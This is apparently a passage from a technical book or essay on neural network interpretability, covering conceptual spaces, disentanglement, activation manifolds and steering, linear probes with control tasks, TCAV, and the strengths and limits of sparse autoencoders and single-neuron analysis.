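The cognitive scientist Lucas Bechberger wanted to automate more of this work. In *Machine Learning in Conceptual Spaces*, Bechberger argued that a conceptual level replaces the one large gap between activity and symbols with two smaller ones, and proposed using learning to close both. One process would learn the dimensions of the conceptual space from raw data such as images, and another would find regions in that space that can be named. Bechberger thought almost any learning algorithm could find the regions, so finding the dimensions is the harder problem.

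Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations*, worked out the proposal for the simple case of colour and shape. The designer can program in the dimensions of colour, which are already known, but a neural network would have to learn those of shape from unlabelled pictures because there are no generally accepted ones. To keep colour out of the shape dimensions, the designer could train the network on black shapes on a white background, or penalise it for learning dimensions that correlate with known ones.

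InfoGAN builds on the generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell those pictures from real ones. The two networks improve by competing, but the random numbers usually have no clear meaning. InfoGAN gives the generator a few extra numbers, called codes, and trains the system so that the discriminator can recover them from the picture, so each code has to visibly affect the picture.

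In *InfoGAN* (2016), Xi Chen and colleagues trained the system on handwritten digits without labels. One code had ten possible values, and two others varied continuously. After training, each value of the first code mostly produced one digit, and matching the values to digits let the code classify digits with a 5 per cent error rate. One continuous code changed the digit's slant and the other its width. On pictures of three-dimensional objects, codes corresponded to viewing angle and lighting.

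This is close to what Bechberger was looking for, but it still relied on human choices. The designers gave the first code ten values, one for each digit, and chose the names "slant" and "width" after looking at the pictures. If a training run had mixed those two qualities, they would have had to choose different names.

### Why some assumptions have to be built in

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its dimensions corresponds to a separate factor in the data, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone.

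Suppose two independent factors z₁ and z₂ generate a set of pictures, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new factors:

- u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
- u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generating process rewritten to start from them produces exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. But changing z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂, so a representation that separates the original factors mixes up the new ones. The pictures provide no evidence about which pair is the real one.

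This can also happen when the factors don't follow a bell curve, whose two-dimensional version looks the same from every angle. Suppose two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can convert each to the bell-curve value with the same percentile, mix the two values as above, and convert the results back to percentiles. The factors (0.8, 0.5) become (0.72, 0.72), and (0.9, 0.5) become (0.82, 0.82). The new factors are again independent and evenly spread, but changing only the first original factor changes both of them. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever there are two or more independent factors with a probability density.

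They also tested six available methods in practice, on seven sets of images, with six settings per method and 50 random starts per setting, for a total of 12,600 trained models. The random start and the setting mattered more than the choice of method. Some of the models were good, but the researchers found no way to pick them out without labels. They also found no sign that disentangled representations let a later task succeed with fewer examples.

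Disentanglement is still possible despite the proof, because a correct assumption can remove the ambiguity. For example, one can recover independent factors if they combine linearly and do not follow bell curves. But the assumption has to fit the data, and one can't confirm that it does from the unlabelled data alone. Bechberger's first learning process therefore needs some outside information about which dimensions people use.

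### Learning from human similarity ratings

Similarity ratings provide some of that information. Bechberger and Kypridemou proposed building a space from ratings of a few items and then training a network to place new pictures in it. New items would then not need new ratings, which would also remove the main practical limit of multidimensional scaling.

In their first test, they used 64 pictures of unfamiliar objects. They made 1,000 altered copies of each, passed them through a network already trained to classify photographs, and took the 2,048 activations in its second-to-last layer. They used a linear regression to predict each picture's coordinates in the space from these activations. They tested the regression on objects left out of its training, and also ran a version with the objects randomly assigned to the wrong points. In four dimensions, the average error was 0.18 with the correct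 points and 0.25 with the shuffled ones, compared with 0.46 for guessing the centre of the space. The shuffled result is odd, because there should be nothing to learn from a random assignment.

The 2019 study used the same pictures and a stricter test, and its results make more sense. It measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. Always guessing the centre gives an R² of 0. In four dimensions, the best regression on the network's activity reached 0.42, compared with 0.10 for one on simplified pixels. A plain regression scored 0.37 with the correct points and −0.18 with shuffled ones. The classifier's activity therefore contains some information about how alike people find objects, although nobody trained the classifier on similarity.

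The study also describes experiments by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, who compared five networks with people's similarity ratings for pictures in six categories, such as animals and furniture. The similarities between pictures in the networks accounted for 19 to 58 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Giving each unit its own weight in the comparison raised this to 35 to 74 per cent. Much of what people notice was present in the networks, but the units were not weighted as people's judgements would weight them.

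Bechberger and Kühnberger compared two ways of predicting coordinates for the line drawings of everyday objects. They either trained a regression on the activity of an unchanged network, or trained the network itself to predict the coordinates while it learned to classify sketches. In four dimensions, R² was 0.52 for the first method and 0.58 for the second. The best result in any space was 0.61, in two dimensions, which they called "clearly not good enough for practical applications". Sanders and Nosofsky had reached about 0.8 with 360 pictures of rocks and an eight-dimensional space, so more data would probably help.

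Training a network to predict human coordinates gives it a conceptual level that its builders chose, as Gärdenfors had in mind for artificial systems. A regression on an unchanged network tests only whether information about human dimensions is present. To find out whether the network uses those dimensions, an investigator has to change the activity and see how the output changes.

### Counting characters on a curve

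Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for a single quantity in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025). They studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it must compute the number of characters in the current line, the line width, and whether the next word will fit. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

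The researchers found that the model stores the number of characters in the current line along a curve. They averaged the residual-stream activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components carried 95 per cent of the variance, and in those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve that looked partly like a helix. A linear regression on the residual stream predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the count lies along a straight direction. A linear regression can do well on such a curve because a helix advances steadily in one direction as it winds.

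The averaging makes the model's activity look simpler than it is. It removes almost everything that varies between texts with the same count, so the six dimensions describe the count, not the whole residual stream. The researchers also needed to know which quantity to average by. Their first probes failed because they had not yet distinguished the position in the line from the line's total width. They made more progress with features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which increases the number of coordinates instead of reducing it. Ten of these features each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and together they traced the curve.

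A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct at moderate activations. Storing 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line would require very large activations, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions. The curve also makes it easy to compare a count with the line width. In a simplified version that uses a circle, count i lies at an angle of 2i degrees and line width k at 2k degrees. Their dot product is cos(2(k − i)°), which is highest when the count equals the width. Rotating the counts forward by 10 degrees moves the peak to the point where five characters remain, whatever the width. If both quantities lay on one straight line, their dot product would be proportional to i × k and would have no peak.

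Gurnee and colleagues found that the weights of one attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, twist the curve for the current character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Other heads use different offsets, and their combined outputs give a finer estimate of the space left on the line. Near the end of the model, the space left and the length of the next word are represented along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

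The interventions supported this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers then tried a more precise change on a line of 42 characters in a text wrapped at 50, where the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. They subtracted the average activity for the actual count and added the average for another:

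new activity = old activity − average for 42 + average for c

Making this change in the six dimensions alone, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, changed whether the model broke the line.

They also used their account to build something like an optical illusion. Some of the counting heads respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" in ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. They tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters.

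This is one of the most complete accounts of a low-dimensional structure in a large model, but the structure represents a quantity that a program can count exactly. Gurnee and colleagues said that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and gets difficult for concepts that are hard to express as a number. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) studied the same question in models whose weights are public, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. T-Tech, the company behind the project, found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

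### Steering along curves

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, argues in *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) that curved structure of this kind is common. It lists examples from many studies, including loops for the days of the week and the months. In image models, colours lie on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness, which are also the dimensions of the colour domain in a conceptual space.

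*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), which cites conceptual spaces as an inspiration, tested whether such structure affects what a model does. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activation vectors across questions with the same correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages and did the same for the model's output probabilities. The outputs for days of the week also formed a loop, because the model gives most of its probability to one day and most of the rest to the days next to it.

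They then moved the activity from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Following the curve from Monday to Thursday took the output through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight line cut across the loop, and probability jumped between non-adjacent days. The clock in an earlier example has the same problem, since the centre of its circle corresponds to no hour.

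The table compares the two kinds of path. The correlations measure how closely distances between activation vectors match distances along the curve of outputs. The departures measure how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering, so lower is better.

| Concept | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, along curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
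| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage is built into the comparison. The curve passes through the average activity for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model is expected to give those answers there. The activity also came from layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where activity and output are expected to have similar shapes. A test in the opposite direction is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the curve of outputs and had a program search for activity that would produce it. For weekdays, the path it found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24.

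In another experiment, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model long sequences made by stepping at random between neighbouring squares. The model's activity came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row of the predicted words and left the column nearly unchanged, while moving along the other did the reverse. This is close to a conceptual space with two independent dimensions, although the researchers had designed the grid and used its layout to fit the sheet.

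They also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. The network's activity for different car positions lay on a curve in 64 dimensions. Changing the activity along this curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while changing it along a straight line blurred the car or made it jump. These frames are better evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99 between distances in activity and in behaviour, because the researchers calculated "behaviour" from the same activity.

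Finding all these curves and sheets depended on known labels or positions. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether abstract concepts, such as a model's refusal to answer, have a similar geometry. Goodfire has been developing a method that looks for curves without labels. One curve it found runs from words that rhyme with "-ore", such as "door", through near-rhymes like "car" to poor ones like "wire". Labels for the sparse-autoencoder features along this curve included "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Legal opinion party labels", and none mentioned rhyme. The pattern became clear only when people looked at the words in order along the whole curve.

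## Finding directions that stand for concepts

Goodfire found its rhyme curve before naming it. An investigator can also start with a concept, such as "noun" or "striped", and search the state space for a direction along which activity varies with the concept.

### Linear probes

The usual tool for this is a probe, trained on labelled examples. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

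where x is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples of the concept and close to 0 for everything else. The points where p is exactly 0.5 form a flat boundary. The vector w points straight across it, so w is the concept direction. For a concept with many values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe has a separate w and b for each value and picks the value with the highest score.

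In the two-unit tomato layer, w = (0.5, −0.5) makes w · x equal to softness. With b = −0.5, the probe separates soft tomatoes from hard ones without error. Suppose the network's output is half the sum of the two units, which is redness. If a tomato's softness rises from 0.6 to 1.0 while its redness stays at 0.9, the activation vector changes from (1.5, 0.3) to (1.9, −0.1), but the output is 0.9 both times. The layer contains information about softness, but the output does not depend on it, so a successful probe shows only that the information is present.

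### Control tasks

Even that conclusion can be too strong, because a probe's success may come from what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if a network's activity preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence it appears in. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every "dog" might count as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

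| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gains only 0.1 points on the real task but is much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change what we conclude about the network. The linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to tell which word is present from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

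Low selectivity means, as Barez and colleagues put it, that we cannot tell what the probe relied on. It does not show that a concept is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that its own probe got 74 per cent of the random tags right. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags measure only the probe's memory. A random tag depends on which word is present, and the network represents that information.

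A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written-out reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. It measured how often each probe ranked a successful vector above a failed one, then subtracted the same figure for its control. The difference was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis and averaged 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

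### Testing whether the network uses a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went from presence to use with a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's recognition of zebras, an investigator does the following:

1. Collect pictures of striped things (about 30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures.
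2. Record the activation vector that each picture produces in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v of length 1 that points straight across its boundary, toward the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate S = ∇h(x) · v, where h is the network's score for "zebra" and ∇h(x) lists how fast that score changes with each activation.
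5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and ∇h(x) is (0.5, −0.1) for one picture, then S is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.22, so a small step toward "striped" would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and accepted a concept only if its scores consistently differed from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and huskies for dogsleds.

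The score ignores the size of the effect, because a tiny positive S counts as much as a large one. In a layer from which the network calculates h linearly, ∇h is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1. The vector may reflect things that merely accompany the concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. Training the "striped" vector against dotted and meshed textures instead of random pictures gives a narrower direction.

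S describes the effect of a very small change. An investigator can also make a large one, for example by removing a direction entirely:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

In the tomato layer, the softness direction is v = (0.71, −0.71). Removing it turns (1.5, 0.3) into (0.9, 0.9), and the output is still 0.9, so this network does not use softness. Removing the redness direction instead gives (0.6, −0.6) and an output of 0. In a large network, the result can be harder to interpret. If the output stays the same, another part of the network may hold a copy of the information. If the output changes, the edit may have created a state that no real input produces.

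### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes and TCAV can find only concepts that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions from activation vectors alone. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder tries to rebuild x from them as a sum of directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

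Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants cᵢ and b to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations, pushing most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Including the length of dᵢ stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long. The list of directions, often called a dictionary, has more entries than the activation vector because a network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions.

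The triangle example from the discussion of superposition shows what the penalty is for. Suppose a two-unit layer stores three features at strength 1, one at a time, so its only activation vectors are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that an autoencoder uses these three vectors as both its encoder weights and its directions, with all constants set to zero. As before, ReLU leaves only the matching feature active. The decoder therefore reconstructs each input perfectly, with a penalty of λ.

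A dictionary with four directions along the unit axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), also reconstructs every input perfectly. But it needs two active features for (−0.5, 0.87), at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty for that input is 1.37λ. Averaged over the three inputs, the penalty is 1.24λ for the axes and λ for the triangle. Reconstruction alone can't distinguish the two dictionaries, but the penalty favours the triangle, which matches the network's features.

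The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how strong features are. For example, if λ is 0.2 and a feature of strength 1 appears alone, the loss (1 − f)² + 0.2f is lowest when the activation f is 0.9. Many newer versions avoid this. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. BatchTopK applies that limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

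The penalty can also cause training to merge features that occur together. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are always active together at strength 1. Using separate directions gives a penalty of 2λ. A single direction (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41 reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of 1.41λ, so training will merge them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together, no method that relies on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

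### Anthropic's experiments of 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98 per cent of those that activated it above 5. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model used the feature, because the autoencoder was trained without any information about the model's predictions.

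To see whether this was typical, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant that a feature or neuron was fairly easy to interpret. The median was 12 for features (scored separately at different levels of activation) and 0 for neurons, meaning that the researcher could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. One person's scores are weak evidence, but features also scored higher than neurons when the scoring was automated.

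Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* presented this intervention to the public as turning up the strength of a concept.

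A feature for errors in computer code passed more varied tests in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It was active on the typo "rihgt" for "right" in three programming languages, but not in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and other faults. Amplifying it made the model report an error in correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Amplifying a feature for addition while the model worked out what a multiplication function would return for 1 and 2 changed the model's answer from 2 to 3.

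The labels are less reliable than these demonstrations suggest. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's name describes only its strongest activations, and that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that weak activations were less specific, and argued that strong ones matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair point about the feature's influence, but anyone using the feature to detect mentions of the bridge would still need to set a high threshold. Amplifying a feature to ten times its maximum also takes the model far outside its normal range.

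### What the dictionaries leave out

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact. To measure the effect of this error, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with the reconstruction and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the activity to zero. Their 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution, and the largest dictionary they reported preserved 94.5 per cent. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in activity.

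Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but only about 60 per cent of the boroughs had features in the largest dictionary. The researchers estimated that finding a dedicated feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. Of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no dedicated feature, since features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

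A larger dictionary also splits features found by a smaller one. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. In the one-layer model, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, split into three. One responded more to letters, another more to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not recognise at first. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of features exists and that smaller dictionaries are summaries of it. If so, splitting does little harm, but nobody knows how many features the ideal set would have.

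A related problem, called absorption, leaves gaps in general features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion". As with the merged pair above, the penalty is lower if the "lion" direction includes the part that means "starts with L" and the general feature stays inactive. Someone who relied on the general feature would conclude that "lion" does not start with L. Matryoshka autoencoders, a 2025 design, reduce this problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity on its own. General features therefore have to cover all their cases.

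### Different runs, different features

If an autoencoder recovers the features a network uses, training it again should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) tested this by training pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one and counted a feature as shared if its two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder directions did too (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

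Separate runs shared 42 per cent of 32,768 features on the small model Pythia 160M, but only 30 per cent of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on the small model, about 35 per cent of a typical run's features appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features were still easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear description is weak evidence that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activity but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

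The older design with an activity penalty gave more consistent results than TopK, and smaller dictionaries were more consistent than larger ones. This may help explain why Bricken and colleagues were more optimistic. They compared dictionaries from two separately trained transformers and found a median correlation of 0.72 between each feature and its closest counterpart.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial defence. Features that recur across runs provide most of the information needed to reconstruct activity and predict text, while the unstable ones contribute less and often respond to rare surface details. The unstable features also tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces from run to run. One run might describe a plane by (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another by (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These pairs share no direction but cover the same plane. Pooling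 the features that recur most often and training them briefly gave more consistent dictionaries without a loss in reconstruction quality. These findings help more with reconstructing or editing activity than with naming concepts, because investigators attach names to single directions.

More training data also helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on up to 50 million activation vectors with references trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million vectors to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller datasets, and automated scores for feature descriptions did not improve steadily with more data, so an investigator relying only on those measures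 would have stopped adding data long before the features settled.

Another 2025 design, the archetypal autoencoder for image models, builds each direction from averages of real activation vectors to improve stability. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) lists it among recent attempts to make dictionaries more reliable.

### When the concepts are unique

Runs can disagree because training failed to find the best dictionary or because there is no single best one. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) address the second possibility in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. They assume that an unknown rule produces the activation vectors from unknown concept strengths, which are drawn from an unknown distribution. Different combinations of distribution and rule may fit the observed vectors equally well, as in Locatello and colleagues' proof about disentangled representations.

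Their framework covers many methods, and for dictionaries it recovers a classic result. The concepts are unique under four conditions:

- The activation vector is a linear function of the concepts, x = Gc, where c lists the concept strengths and each column of G is a concept direction.
- At most s concepts are active at once.
- Every combination of up to s concepts occurs, with freely varying strengths.
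- Any 2s of the directions are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

Uniqueness here does not fix the order of the list or the scale and sign of each concept. Part of the proof shows that each activation vector has only one description in terms of these directions with at most s active concepts. Suppose c and c′ each have at most s active concepts and produce the same activation vector. Then G(c − c′) = 0. The difference c − c′ has at most 2s nonzero entries, so if it were not zero, some 2s directions would be linearly dependent. The last condition rules this out, so c = c′.

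The rest of the proof shows that the directions are unique. If s is 1, the data lie along one line per concept, and these lines give the directions. For larger s, each combination of s concepts fills its own flat sheet, and a concept's direction is the line where all the sheets that involve it meet.

The triangle meets the conditions when only one feature is active at a time, because any two of its directions are independent. It fails when two can be active, because that would require four independent directions and a plane has only two. For example, features 1 and 2 at strength 1 produce the same vector as feature 3 at strength −1. Opposite pairs, which Elhage and colleagues' toy networks often learned, fail the conditions even with one active feature. Real feature strengths may never be negative, which would make it possible to tell the members of a pair apart, but the theorem does not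 assume this.

The independence condition is hard to check for a large dictionary because there are so many possible sets of directions. A simple test is enough in some cases. If no two of k directions of length 1 overlap by more than μ, and (k − 1)μ is below 1, the directions are independent. Overlaps of up to 0.1 guarantee independence for only 10 directions, which allows five active concepts. With 300 active concepts, about the upper limit of the average for Claude 3 Sonnet, every overlap would have to be below about 0.0017. Random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically overlap by 0.016. Directions that fail this test may still be independent.

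Squires and Ravikumar note that ordinary sparse autoencoders lack the guarantee, because they enforce a linear decoder and sparsity but not independence. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that fits exactly, so it does not cover a feature stored on a curve, such as the hour on a clock. The condition about combinations is doubtful for language, since the word "lion" always starts with L. Squires and Ravikumar suggest that weak supervision, such as a few labels or the known effects of interventions, could make up for missing conditions.

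Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result about runs with different amounts of data. The runs' features converge if the runs share an objective, the data are sufficient, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique. The rise from 2 to 29 per cent suggests that a shortage of data causes some of the disagreement, while Paulo and Belrose blame the many imperfect solutions in which training can get stuck. Proving that the best solution is unique would not solve either problem.

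### Features in random networks

An autoencoder may also find features unrelated to what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored how well each description identified the tokens that activated the feature.

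In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially for larger models. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a control where the same word got new random numbers each time it appeared. This is probably because text is already sparse and structured. A random network still gives the same word similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "span" or "file" that is easy to describe.

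Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in deeper layers of trained networks, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but stayed low in random networks, where most features were tied to one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and similarly found many features for single tokens, but few others that made sense.

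This result casts more doubt on the scores than on the autoencoders. A good average score for descriptions does not show that the features reflect anything the network learned, so Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones. Intervening on features is a further check, because changing a feature in a random network has no sensible effect on the output. The Arabic and code-error features passed that kind of test, but researchers had chosen them for close study.

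### Tests on practical tasks

By 2025, researchers were asking whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools at anything useful. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared them with linear probes, which needed little compute, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that year that the autoencoders did worse. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

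Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of that work, reports that probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat other methods, even in difficult conditions. It adds that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

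A linear probe uses labels to find the direction that best separates the examples, and it has access to the whole activation vector. A probe on autoencoder features can use only the information the autoencoder kept, and the autoencoder learned its features without the task's labels. The autoencoder could help if it removed noise or misleading correlations, but in these tests it rarely helped enough to make up for the lost information.

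Defenders reply that the tests used concepts that people had already labelled. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. For example, nobody would have thought to train a probe for text hidden in base64, which has its own feature. Kantamneni and colleagues tested some tasks closer to discovery, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. Autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods without them gave similar results. The argument for discovery is plausible, but to support it, researchers will need cases where an autoencoder finds something that simpler searches miss.

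## Reading single neurons

A sparse autoencoder approximates the model, and training it again may produce a different set of features. Neurons are part of the model itself, so they are exact and the same for everyone who examines it. Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed unreadable, but several studies in 2026 argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### The case against neurons

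A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two others that Dreyer and colleagues found in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, another image classifier. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

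Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in its one-layer transformer had scored 0 for interpretability. Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, wrote in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes another attempt from 2023, which drew a graph of the token sequences that activate each neuron. The graphs were accurate in early layers but less so in later ones, and the method worked only on an uncommon type of transformer.

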